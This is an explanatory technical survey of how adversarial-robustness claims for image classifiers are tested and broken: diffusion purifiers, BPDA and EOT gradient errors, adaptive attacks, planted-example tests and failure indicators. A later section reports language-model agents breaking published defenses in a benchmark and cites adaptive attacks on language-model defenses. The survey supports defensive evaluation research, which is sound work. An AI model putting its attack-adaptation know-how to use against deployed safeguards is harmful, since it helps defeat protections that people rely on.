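Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. A purification defense adds noise to the input image, has a diffusion model remove it, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The noise is meant to obscure the adversarial change, and the diffusion model is meant to restore a natural image.

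This defense is difficult to attack properly because it is random and has many steps. Storing every step for the gradient calculation takes a lot of memory, so testers often used shortcuts. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) reports that most purification papers treated BPDA as the strongest white-box attack. But diffusion purifiers noticeably change even unaltered images, so the identity function that BPDA substitutes for them is a poor approximation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) gives this as the reason BPDA works well against blurring and JPEG compression but much less well here.

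A program can compute the exact gradient by recomputing each step during the backward pass instead of storing it. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) report errors in every earlier implementation of this method that they examined. In some, rounding probably caused the backward pass to run the diffusion model at slightly different time steps from the forward pass. Some attacks averaged too few random draws. For purifiers that repeatedly compare their output with the original image, earlier programs omitted the part of the gradient that came from those comparisons.

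Kassis and colleagues corrected the gradients and tested the defenses on 256 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. To isolate the effect of the gradients, they first kept the usual scoring method of purifying the final altered image once and checking its label. Accuracy under attack for DiffPure, one of the original diffusion defenses, was 48.05%, down from the 62.11% an earlier team had reported, even though the new attack used only 10 steps and earlier ones had used up to 100. With 256 images, the margin of error on the new figure is about 6 points either way, too small to explain the drop.

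Kassis and colleagues also changed the scoring rule. A single random draw shows whether one attempt worked, but an attacker may be able to submit the same image many times. An altered image that fools the defense in 7% of draws has about a 52% chance of fooling it at least once in ten. When they counted an image as broken if any of ten draws gave a wrong label, they measured 17.19% for DiffPure. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had also criticized the single draw in *DiffHammer*, and their comparable figure was 36.91%, using PGD instead of AutoAttack.

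The stricter rule makes sense for a spam filter, where attackers can retry freely, but it also makes any randomized defense look worse as the number of draws grows. Kassis and colleagues therefore also tested a version of the defense that purifies ten copies and takes a majority vote. DiffPure scored 39.45% with exact gradients and 72.27% under BPDA. Both attacks were scored by the same rule, so the gap shows how far BPDA can overstate a diffusion purifier's robustness. Even with exact gradients, DiffPure kept some robustness within the l-infinity budget.

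The largest correction was for MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise and uses the input image only for comparison. Earlier programs ignored the gradient from such comparisons, which is the only gradient this defense has. Its published accuracy was 92.67%. With the gradient restored, accuracy was 25.78% by majority vote and 2.73% if one wrong answer in 128 draws counted as a failure. The majority-vote figure is fairer, because if each draw had even a 2% chance of error, only about 8% of images would pass all 128.

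Researchers still disagree about EOT. Wang and colleagues argue that averaging over all draws can misdirect the attack, and that it should focus on the draws where the defense is vulnerable. When Kassis and colleagues tested this approach with corrected gradients, it made almost no difference on DiffPure. It did worse on a second purifier, where it failed on 25.39% of images under majority vote, compared with 16.8% for the standard attack. This suggests that the faulty gradients were the bigger problem, though the evidence comes from one team and a small set of images.

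Kassis and colleagues also used smooth changes spread over neighbouring pixels to reduce DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 3%, even with majority voting. That attack limits how different the image looks rather than how much each pixel changes, so the result doesn't refute claims of robustness to changes of at most 8/255 per pixel. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% accuracy for two standard diffusion purifiers under the same attack, and much higher accuracy for its own new purifier.

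### What a gradient-free attack catches and misses

Attacks that never use gradients can get around gradient masking, but not all of them do. In the rounding example, the Square Attack would succeed quickly because it always uses the full budget, so it tries 0.42 and 0.58. SPSA would not, because it compares scores at nearby points, and 0.49 and 0.51 both round to 0.5.

The results on real networks are mixed. The table combines figures from Croce and Hein with the masked run from Li and colleagues. The gradient attack is PGD for the TRADES network and Auto-PGD for the others, and both use the cross-entropy loss.

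| Masked network | Gradient attack, % | Square Attack, % | AutoAttack, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores that jump abruptly (Xiao and colleagues) | 39.99 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Scores so large that the gradient becomes zero | 79.67 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Masked TRADES run, CIFAR-100 | 28.72 | 12.15 | 10.42 |
| Imbalanced gradients (adversarial interpolation) | 71.40 | 66.88 | 36.45 |

The Square Attack reveals the weaknesses of the first three networks, but it overestimates the robustness of the fourth by about 30 percentage points. Ma and colleagues found that SPSA succeeded on 24.8% of images for this fourth network, slightly fewer than PGD, and on 40.3% when they gave it the two-stage loss from Margin Decomposition. The original loss was misdirecting the search, and estimating its gradient in another way doesn't change that. Random guessing didn't help either, as 100,000 random changes to each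 of 1,000 images that had survived PGD produced no misclassifications.

Randomized defenses are also hard for gradient-free attacks, because a change may improve the score only by chance. Croce and Hein adapted the Square Attack by averaging 20 outputs for each attempted change, which left time for only 1,000 attempts per image. On one randomized network with 82.39% ordinary accuracy, the adapted attack left 78.61% of images correctly classified, while Auto-PGD with averaged gradients left 48.81%.

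## Attacks designed for a particular defense

An adaptive attack is designed to exploit the way a particular defense works. BPDA helps attackers build such attacks on defenses that use rounding, and EOT on defenses that use randomness. A fixed collection such as AutoAttack runs the same searches on every network, so it doesn't adjust to a mechanism that its designers didn't foresee.

Researchers tuned the collection on older defenses, so a newer defense may happen to break an assumption that all the attacks share. Because the collection is public, a developer can also design a defense to break that assumption. Croce and colleagues invite outsiders to attack the networks on their leaderboard adaptively, partly to stop developers from fitting new defenses to AutoAttack. Tests of language models have the same problem. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) reports success rates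 of 0–1% in an attacker's first round and 7.9–16.8% over 15 adaptive rounds. In *AutoDojo* (2026), an adaptive attack got past four of five defenses that had withstood a fixed attack.

### Defensive distillation and ten detectors

In 2016, Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation, one of the first defenses to be defeated by an adaptive attack. The developer trains one network, then trains a second to reproduce the first one's probabilities. During training, both networks divide their scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. In use, the second network skips the division, so the scores it converts are unusually large and the gradient of the cross-entropy nearly vanishes. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues note in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that an attacker can break the defense simply by dividing the scores by a large constant, which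 makes the gradient usable again.

Other developers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten such methods in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. At that time, hardly any developers tested their defenses with adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, about a third did so in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020.

### Thirteen defenses from leading conferences

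Tramèr and colleagues wanted to know whether these newer tests were good enough. They chose thirteen defenses from three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Each had to illustrate a distinct idea, and if they expected two to fail for the same reason, they took only one. They reported on every defense they chose, which rules out cherry-picking by result. But because they picked the thirteen by hand, their results can't show what share of all defenses would fail.

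For each defense, the team read the paper and source code and listed possible reasons the original test had missed adversarial examples. They then designed a loss to exploit the suspected weakness, ran an attack, and revised the loss if the attack failed.

Tramèr and colleagues used a hypothesis to design an attack on a defense based on error-correcting codes. The defense combines several networks, each of which answers a different yes-or-no question about the image. Its developers reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. Because that budget is enough to turn any image into a uniform grey square, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that something must be blocking the developers' attack. They found a chain of exponentials and logarithms in the code that made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing these steps and using a margin loss cut accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from the published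 57% to below 20%. Aiming at each wrong label in turn, with five starts per label, cut it to below 5%.

All thirteen defenses were weaker than their developers had claimed. Twelve of the developer teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for six of the defenses. The budget is about 8/255, except for ensemble diversity, where it is 0.01 (about 2.6/255).

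| Defense | How it works | Accuracy under the developers' attack, % | Accuracy under the new attack, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | each layer passes on only its largest outputs | 50.0 | 0.16 |
| Error-correcting codes | several networks answer different yes-or-no questions | 57 | under 5 |
| Ensemble diversity | averages networks trained to differ on the wrong labels | 48.4 | 0 |
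| ME-Net, with adversarial training | drops random pixels and reconstructs the image | 50 | 32 |
| Mixup inference | blends the image with random others and averages the scores | about 57 | 43.9 |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | uses a separate adversarially trained detector for each label | 55 | 37 |

### From 48.4% to zero

The ensemble diversity defense averages the probabilities from several networks. During training, extra terms in the loss reward the networks for distributing probability differently among the wrong labels. This is meant to make a change to the input that fools one network less likely to fool the others.

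Tramèr and colleagues found the published results odd. At a budget of 0.02, the defense scored 30.4%, more than the 27.8% of a leading adversarially trained network. PGD also did worse from random starting points than from the original image, although random starts usually help. The developers had used only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so a pixel value starting from the original image could reach the edge of its allowed range only if all ten steps went in the same direction. Tramèr and colleagues therefore suspected that the attacks had stopped too early.

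| Attack | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Developers' published result | 48.4 |
| Steps three times as large | 26 |
| 50 steps | 20 |
| 250 steps | 10 |
| 250 steps, three runs per image | 7 |
| Brendel-Bethge attack added | 5 |
| Brendel-Bethge attack repeated on the remaining images | 0 |

Using more than 250 steps made no further difference, so a different kind of search was needed for the last images. The Brendel-Bethge attack starts from a heavily altered image that the network already gets wrong, then moves towards the original along the boundary between right and wrong answers.

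These changes only made standard attacks run properly, and none exploited the way the ensemble works. A good fixed collection of attacks achieves much of the same effect by setting its own step sizes and combining different searches. The developers had used many attacks, but three of them were closely related to PGD and likely to fail together.

### A detector that knew the usual attacks

Attacking a detector requires more adaptation, because the altered image has to fool the classifier and also look ordinary to the detector. One of the thirteen defenses, published by Roth and colleagues in 2019, adds random noise to an image and checks how the scores change. Call the score of the predicted label minus the score of a rival label the lead. The detector rejects the image if noise reduces the lead too much. Here is an example with invented numbers:

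| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Altered by PGD | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Altered by a minimum-norm attack | 0.1 | −3 | 3.1 |

PGD keeps raising the loss, so it makes the network abnormally confident in the wrong label. A minimum-norm attack stops just past the decision boundary, where a little noise is enough to change the answer. A detector that rejects inputs with reductions above 2 detects both attacks.

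Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an unaltered image $x_t$ from another class and searched for an altered image $x'$ with the same scores, by minimizing

$$\|z(x')-z(x_t)\|_2^2,$$

where *z* is the list of scores. The altered image then has an ordinary lead. Roth and colleagues had claimed that their detector caught 71.4% of adversarial examples at 8/255. With score matching, it caught 17%, and a version with ten kinds of noise caught 10%. When the attackers also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none, although it still rejected some unaltered images. The attack fooled the classifier every time.

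AutoAttack would be a poor test of this detector, because none of its losses gives the search a reason to keep the lead ordinary.

### Known techniques, poorly applied

Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses with techniques that other researchers had already published. They therefore described the problem with defense evaluations as "methodological rather than technical". Developers often took an attack that had broken an earlier defense and ran it on the new one without adapting it. Tramèr and colleagues write that almost all of the thirteen papers included an adaptive attack, though they list three in their notes that did not.

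The Mixup inference paper, for instance, tested the defense by averaging several altered versions of an image, each generated by an attack that ignored the blending step. Averaging failed attempts rarely produces a successful one. Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in every step of the attack, which lowered accuracy to 43.9%. The same network without the defense had 42.5%, so the blending added almost no protection.

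The original evaluation of asymmetrical adversarial training used an attack with an unsuitable loss. The defense has one detector for each label, and one version accepts an image if the detector for the predicted label gives it a high enough score. An attacker needs to fool only one wrong label's detector, but the attack raised the scores of all of them, which wasted part of the perturbation budget. Even a perfect search can fail with a loss that rises without bringing the attack closer to its goal. Aiming at one label at a time reduced robust accuracy for this version from 30% to 11%.

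### Automating the search for an attack

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each needs careful tuning to its defense. A year later, Yao, Bielik and colleagues automated part of the work in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021). They noticed that experts build most adaptive attacks from the same components, and wrote a program called Adaptive AutoAttack (A³) that searches combinations of them. The program can change the attack algorithm, its settings and its loss. It can also remove a network layer or apply BPDA to it.

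The program first runs Auto-PGD on modified versions of the network and keeps the one that is easiest to attack. It uses this version to generate altered images but tests them on the real network. Next, it tries many attacks on a small sample of images, keeps the best quarter of the attacks, doubles the sample, and repeats until one attack is left. With 64 attacks and 100 images to start, 16 attacks would go on to 200 images and four to 400. That makes 11,200 attempts on single images, compared with 25,600 if all 64 attacks ran on 400 images. The program then looks for another attack for the images on which the first one failed.

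Yao and colleagues tested A³ on 24 defenses. On ten of them, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. On the other 14, the two were about equal or A³ was slightly stronger. AutoAttack was adequate for more than half of these defenses, but a tester could not have identified which ones from its score alone. A³ can only combine components that people have given it. For example, it includes score matching because researchers had already used it against detectors. Yao and colleagues say that inventing truly new attacks still requires experts.

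### Language-model agents as attackers

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model writes and runs code to complete a task. It can read a defense's source code and is not limited to a fixed list of components. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents can break published defenses without human help. They started from 612,495 papers, narrowed these to 211 suitable defenses with public code, and managed to run the code for 46. This gave 51 implementations, because some papers had more than one version. For comparison, they added 24 defenses from an online course, whose creators had rewritten them to be easy to analyse.

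The agent receives the defense's code, a working way to get its predictions, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It must return versions of the images altered within that budget. An attack succeeds if it lowers the defense's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on the unaltered images.

The benchmark's published version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), gives these success rates:

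| Attacker | Course defenses, % | Research code, % |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79 | 30 |
| Several agents combined | 87 | 37 |

The two Claude models scored almost the same on the course defenses, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the real ones. Testing on the course defenses alone would not have revealed most of that difference.

Many of the failures had little to do with attack design. In the benchmark's first version, the best agent on research code, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 implementations. It couldn't build a correct, usable version of the prediction step for 20 of them or get a usable gradient for another nine. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in it.

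The highest possible score is also unknown, because even a perfect attacker would fail against any defense that really keeps more than half its accuracy. A successful attack does not prove that the original defense is broken, since the team may have simplified it or chosen poor settings.

These scores are probably out of date. Opus 4 is a 2025 model, and the public attack logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, include nothing newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *Claudini* (2026), agents designed algorithms for attacking language models, and these algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The 2025 results are therefore a weak guide to what current agents could do against image defenses.

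### Fixed or adaptive tests

The result of an adaptive evaluation depends on the evaluator's skill and effort. On Xiao and colleagues' network, which uses k-winners-take-all, repeated runs of the Square Attack left 7.40% of images correctly classified. On what appears to be a different network with the same defense, Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.16%. Their attack averaged 20,000 gradients at each of 100 steps, or two million per image, which is too much computation for a routine test of every network. An attack that its designers call adaptive may also be weak. ME-Net's developers designed two adaptive attacks, and both did worse than PGD with BPDA.

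Adaptive evaluations are also hard to standardize. Yao and colleagues count nine different losses in the attacks on the thirteen defenses. If different people attack two defenses with different methods, a gap of a few points between the results may reflect the attackers' effort rather than the defenses' robustness.

A failed adaptive attack proves no more than any other failed attack. Tramèr and colleagues stopped at 37% for the stronger version of asymmetrical adversarial training. They thought a much lower figure was unlikely because the defense was simple, and doubling the steps and using ten restarts lowered the figure by only about one more point. But they acknowledged that their evaluation remains empirical without a certificate.

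Croce and colleagues argue that a fixed collection of attacks is useful as a reproducible minimum test. Anyone can rerun AutoAttack and compare the result with other networks' results. An earlier project, RobustML, listed robustness claims and relied on outside researchers to submit attacks, but Croce and colleagues found that they did so too rarely. Their own leaderboard therefore relies on AutoAttack, with adaptive attacks as an addition.

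It seems best to run AutoAttack before designing an adaptive attack. If AutoAttack finds adversarial examples for most images, the robustness claim is false and no adaptive attack is needed. If it finds few, an adaptive attack is the natural next step, especially for a defense with an unusual component.

Adversarial training has held up much better than most other defenses under both kinds of test. Plain adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks had between 44% and 47% accuracy under attack in the 2018 tests and the 2020 re-evaluation. In 2021, Croce and colleagues reported that the best entries on their leaderboard were still variants of adversarial training. For one widely studied adversarially trained network, the results of the three best attacks then known differed by at most 0.07 points. Tramèr and colleagues found that adding a new defense to adversarial training could make it worse.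 ME-Net with adversarial training had 32% accuracy under attack, while the same kind of network with adversarial training alone had over 40%.

This is probably partly because plain adversarial training adds no component to the finished network that an attacker could remove or bypass. Researchers have also spent years developing attacks on these networks, so their resistance to those attacks is better evidence than a new defense passing its first test. But that evidence does not necessarily apply to every network trained this way, since label smoothing and some TRADES settings have produced masked gradients.

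## How to check that an attack was strong enough

When many images survive an attack, the tester needs to know how likely the attack was to find adversarial examples on this network. Its record on other networks helps only a little, because an attack can rank near the top of AttackBench's optimality scores and still fail on a new defense. The tester can look for signs that the attack malfunctioned, or run it on a problem with a known answer.

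### Results that can't be right

Some combinations of results are impossible if every attack works properly. Carlini and colleagues listed them in their 2019 checklist. They included each item because it would have exposed flaws in several earlier evaluations.

One check is to remove the perturbation budget. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an l-infinity budget of 1 lets the attacker replace the image with any other, including one from a different class, so the attack is faulty if accuracy stays above zero. A budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image the same uniform grey. The network gives that grey image a single label, which is correct for only a tenth of the images if there are ten equally common classes, so a working attack can't leave accuracy above 10%. At smaller budgets, accuracy must never rise as the budget grows.

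More steps should never weaken an attack that keeps its best result. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps. If the success rate goes up, the attack had stopped too early. The success rate of white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at 8/255 generally levels off within 100 or 1,000 steps, but some cases have needed a million. A stable result can still be wrong, as PGD's was on the adversarial interpolation network.

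Many-step attacks should beat one-step attacks, since they could take the same single step and then improve on the result. If FGSM, a one-step attack, does better than PGD, a many-step attack, PGD probably has a bug or a bad step size. Plotting the loss at each step for a single image can help find the cause. A loss that keeps jumping back down suggests the steps are too large.

White-box attacks should beat black-box ones because a white-box attacker can always ignore the gradients and run the black-box attack. If a black-box method such as the Square Attack or examples made on another network does better, the likely cause is gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing the attacks image by image, since equal average success rates can hide images on which only the black-box attack succeeds. Random noise should do worst of all, and they suggest testing this with a few hundred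 thousand random changes to each of about a hundred images.

If the results violate any of these rules, at least one attack was too weak. But if all the attacks miss the same adversarial examples, no comparison will reveal the problem. Carlini and colleagues call their list "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warn against following it mechanically.

They also suggest trying attacks on easier targets. For a randomized defense, the tester can fix the random numbers, confirm that the attack now succeeds, and gradually bring the randomness back. A new attack should also work on defenses that others have already broken.

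### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, developed a test that changes the defended network itself, so that every tested image is certain to have an adversarial example. For each image, the tester does the following:

1. Make 999 copies with random changes of at most 95% of the budget, and one copy with every colour value changed by the full budget. This last copy is the planted example.
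2. Run the original and all the copies through every layer of the network except the last.
3. Replace the last layer with a new one that has only two labels. Train it to give one label to the original and the 999 copies, and the other to the planted example. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the developers' attack on the modified network, starting from the original image. It succeeds if it finds any allowed change that produces the second label.
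5. Try about as many random changes as the attack made queries.

The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and the pass mark is 95%. The success rate of random changes shows how hard the test is. If random changes also succeed often, a pass is only weak evidence that the attack was strong enough.

Keeping the earlier layers matters because anything in them that obstructs the attack will still obstruct it. Zimmermann and colleagues also rescale the new layer so that its scores cover the same range as the original network's. Otherwise an attack that fails on very large scores might pass the test only because the new scores are smaller.

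The tester can make the test harder by moving the threshold between the two labels closer to the planted example. Suppose the new layer computes a single number, which is at most 1.8 for the 999 copies and 2.8 for the planted example. Many other changes might also count as adversarial with a threshold of 2.0, but hardly any would with a threshold of 2.799. On one defense, the original PGD attack had left 32.32% of images correctly classified, Auto-PGD 8.16% and FAB 0.71%. As the threshold moved towards the planted example, PGD and Auto-PGD succeeded less often, but FAB still succeeded every time.

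Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack passes, if it ever does. Because the tester has so much control over the difficulty, a report should always give the success rate of random guessing next to the test score.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defenses, and 11 of the original evaluations failed. Nobody had broken two of those 11 defenses before. On one of the two, by Sarkar and colleagues, the original attack found the planted example for only 4% of images. If it were equally poor at finding natural adversarial examples, a failed attack would lower a 50% probability that one exists only to 49%. The code let part of the network keep changing during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and increased the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 100% on the test,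 and the defense's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

The other was a detector by Yang and colleagues. For detectors, the planted example must be one the detector accepts. A second version of the test reverses the detector's decisions, so the attack must find an example the detector would normally reject. An attack that ignores the detector is unlikely to pass both versions. The original attack scored 26% and 63% on the two versions. A new attack that also targeted the detector scored 99% and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

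Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the developers had set the attack to move away from the network's predicted label instead of the true one, so it corrected the network's mistakes on some images. The test can't reveal this error because the modified network always classifies the original image correctly. In the other, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, which made the test too easy.

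Most of the stronger attacks that had broken the 13 defenses passed the test, but four failed it. A failed test therefore doesn't invalidate the adversarial examples an attack finds, but it means that the images that survive the attack are poor evidence of robustness. All 13 original evaluations were flawed, and 11 failed the test. The test therefore often catches a bad evaluation, but these results don't show how often it would reject a good one.

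### Six ways for an attack to fail

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, observe that researchers have mostly neglected the 2019 checklist because it is hard to apply. They defined six failures of gradient-based attacks that a program can detect:

| Failure | Indicator | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing gradient | The gradient is zero or the program can't compute it | BPDA |
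| Unstable gradient | The loss differs by 10% or more on average at 100 points very close to the image | Average over random draws or nearby points (EOT) |
| Discarded success | The last image doesn't fool the network, but an earlier one did | Return the best image |
| Unfinished search | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or a larger step size |
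| Poor substitute | The altered image fools the substitute network but not the defended one | Include the whole defense in the attack |
| Dead end | The attack fails even without a budget | Change the loss |

The tester first checks for missing or unstable gradients on ten images, because either problem would make a full run pointless. If the attack is still failing and nothing else explains why, the tester finishes with the dead-end check, also on ten images.

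Suppose the best loss rises from 1 to 5 over 100 steps, and from 4.8 to 5 in the last ten. Those ten steps account for 0.2/4, or 5%, of the improvement, so the unfinished-search indicator triggers and the search needs more steps. An attack with only ten steps triggers the indicator whenever the loss improves at all, because the last ten steps are the whole run.

An attack can find an image that fools the network and then discard it for a later one that doesn't. Pintor and colleagues found that this could happen with PGD in CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6, because all four returned the last image even if an earlier one had succeeded. In the original attack on k-winners-take-all, a defense by Xiao and colleagues, successes were discarded for 23% of images. Keeping them would by itself have lowered robust accuracy from 67% to about 44%.

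Pintor and colleagues repeated the original evaluations of seven defenses and then applied the remedies. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, measured on 100 images per defense. That is a small sample, but the drops are much too large to be due to chance.

| Defense | Failures detected in the original attack | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | After remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
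| Defensive distillation | missing gradient, dead end | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| k-winners-take-all | unstable gradient, discarded success, unfinished search, dead end | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 |
| Random input transformations | unstable gradient, discarded success, unfinished search | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Ensemble diversity | unfinished search, dead end | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A detector by Yu and colleagues | unfinished search, poor substitute, dead end | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
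| JPEG compression, with a layer that distorts the scores | poor substitute | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 |
| Deep neural rejection, which adds a "reject" label | unfinished search, dead end | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 |

For JPEG compression, the original attack and Auto-PGD both ran on an undefended substitute because the compression step has no usable gradient. No indicator triggered for either of the two comparison networks, an undefended one with 0% robust accuracy and an adversarially trained one with 48%.

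Auto-PGD's results depended heavily on the loss. The distilled network still classified 99% of images correctly when the attack used cross-entropy, but none when it used DLR. On Yu and colleagues' detector, cross-entropy worked far better than DLR. On deep neural rejection, DLR failed because the scores were often nearly equal, which made its denominator extremely small. In all three cases, the run with the unsuitable loss also hit a dead end on some images, so the indicator would have flagged it.

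On the k-winners-take-all defense, the unfinished-search and dead-end indicators still triggered after the remedies. The warnings were justified, because Tramèr and colleagues had already broken an adversarially trained version of the defense almost completely.

The dead-end indicator is harder to interpret on networks that may really be robust. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD on six more published defenses, most of them forms of adversarial training, and it hit dead ends on two to ten of the ten images for each defense. They concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable, which seems too strong, because an attack can hit a dead end when the perturbation size is unlimited and still search thoroughly within 8/255.

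### Two cheaper screens

The first-order stationarity condition (FOSC) measures whether an attack has finished climbing. Let δ be the change at the end of the attack and *g* the gradient of the loss there. Ignoring the limits on valid pixel values, the most that any other allowed change could still raise the loss, if the loss were linear, is

$$\max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}(\delta'-\delta)\cdot g=\varepsilon\|g\|_1-\delta\cdot g.$$

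Suppose a single colour value has a gradient of 3 and a budget of 8/255. If the attack has raised the value by 2/255, the check multiplies the gradient by the unused budget to get 3 × 6/255, or about 0.07, so the attack has room to improve. At the full 8/255, the result is zero. The result is also zero when the gradient is zero, as it is at a rounding step, so an attack stuck there looks as if it has finished.

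Talluri uses the name FOSC for a different quantity, the average gradient size in Auto-ART's masking check, which does not show whether an attack has converged. This measure flagged the two networks with the lowest robust accuracy (60.27% and 43.21%) among ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. A network that is easy to attack often has a steep loss, so the flags may reflect ordinary vulnerability. Talluri offers no separate evidence that either network masks its gradients.

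The other screen is Auto-ART's quick robustness estimate, the Robustness Diagnostic Index. It is a variant of the Robustness Difference Index that Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025) introduced in *RDI*:

$$\text{RDI}=\frac{d_{\text{inter}}-d_{\text{intra}}}{\max(d_{\text{inter}},d_{\text{intra}})}.$$

Here $d_{\text{intra}}$ is the average distance from an image's features to the centre of its predicted class, and $d_{\text{inter}}$ is the average distance from the class centres to their common centre. Talluri instead measures the distances between pairs of class centres, so values from the two versions aren't comparable.

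Computing the original index took 4.4 seconds on average, compared with 133 seconds for PGD. Song and colleagues tested it on five image datasets and one speech dataset. Their networks included an image transformer and two speech transformers, although Talluri writes that they used only convolutional networks, the older standard design for images. The index rose with accuracy under attack on every dataset, but some of the attacks were weak. On CIFAR-10, PGD took ten steps of 0.0025 with a budget of 0.1, so it could move a colour value by only a quarter of the budget from its starting point. Talluri set the cut-offs for "high" or "low" robustness on the same ten CIFAR-10 networks used to test the index.

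A low index value on a network with high measured robust accuracy is a good reason to try a better attack, but the index can't confirm that an attack was strong.

### When every check passes

If an attack passes every check, the tester can rule out the faults those checks detect. But as Pintor and colleagues point out, a stronger attack may still lower the result.

The planted-example test has the same limitation, because an attack can find the planted adversarial example and miss natural ones. For instance, an attack on the real network can waste its budget on the wrong target label, as happened in the original evaluation of asymmetrical adversarial training, but this can't happen on the modified network, which has only two labels. An attack that finds every planted example could therefore still miss any share of the natural ones.

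## Perturbations the test did not include

Even if an attack missed nothing, so that measured and true robust accuracy were equal, the result would cover only the changes that the threat model allows. A real attacker may make a larger change, spread it differently across the pixels, or make a change that a norm describes badly, such as rotating the image.

### A different budget

If a network's accuracy under a perfect search for adversarial examples is 60% at a perturbation size of 8/255, it is at least 60% at 4/255 and at most 60% at 16/255. Within those bounds, one network can be more accurate than another at one perturbation size and less accurate at a different size.

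In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) measured how often a network's robustness ranking changes with the perturbation budget. They took 30 published robust networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, and 1,000 images for each. They ranked the networks by AutoAttack score at ten budgets, including the one RobustBench uses. Under l2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places. Under l-infinity, all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two.

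Some of these changes in ranking are unsurprising, because at budgets near zero the ranking follows ordinary accuracy. With 1,000 images, networks about a point apart can also swap places by chance. But some reversals happen above the standard budget of 4/255. At that budget, an ImageNet network by Rodriguez-Munoz and colleagues scores 53.9% and one by Chen and colleagues scores 45.2%. The second network's accuracy falls more slowly as the budget grows, and it leads at larger budgets. Anyone who expects changes larger than 4/255 could therefore pick the wrong network from the standard ranking.

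### Two frontiers

Scionis and colleagues propose ranking networks by the whole robustness curve, which they measure with minimum-norm attacks. Their pool contains seven attacks, including a new version of Auto-PGD that shrinks its perturbation budget after each success and enlarges it after each failure. Each attack gets up to 1,000 queries per run. Most can also run from five random starting points and aim at each of nine wrong labels, so a single attack can use 15,000 queries on one image.

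For each image, the team records the smallest adversarial change that any run finds. The curve computed from these changes is the attack frontier, the lowest curve that the pool can produce. Running the whole pool on every new network would take a lot of computation, so a program searches for a combination of attacks that needs less computation and comes close to the frontier. It starts with no queries allocated and, at each step, gives one attack more queries, choosing the increase that adds most to average optimality per extra query. Average optimality is AttackBench's measure of closeness to the best known result. If 100 extra queries for one attack add 0.2 points and 500 for another add 0.5, the program chooses the first increase, because its gain per query is twice as large.

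The team chose the combinations using 17 of the networks and tested them on the other 13. It saved the combinations at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. The table compares the 12,000-query combinations with AutoAttack on the 13 test networks.

| Norm | At least as strong over the whole curve | At least as strong at the standard budget | Average robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
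| l1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| l2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| l-infinity | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The new method is clearly better under l2. Under l-infinity, AutoAttack is still the better choice for a tester who needs only the score at the standard budget. Comparing whole curves may also be slightly unfair to AutoAttack, which works at one budget at a time. Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines, which overstates the area under the curve wherever the true curve falls below those lines.

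The defense frontier is the corresponding best case for networks. For each image, it takes the largest of the networks' smallest adversarial changes. Here is an example with two networks and invented distances in units of 1/255:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 2 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Network B | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Defense frontier | 6 | 9 | 4 | 6.33 |

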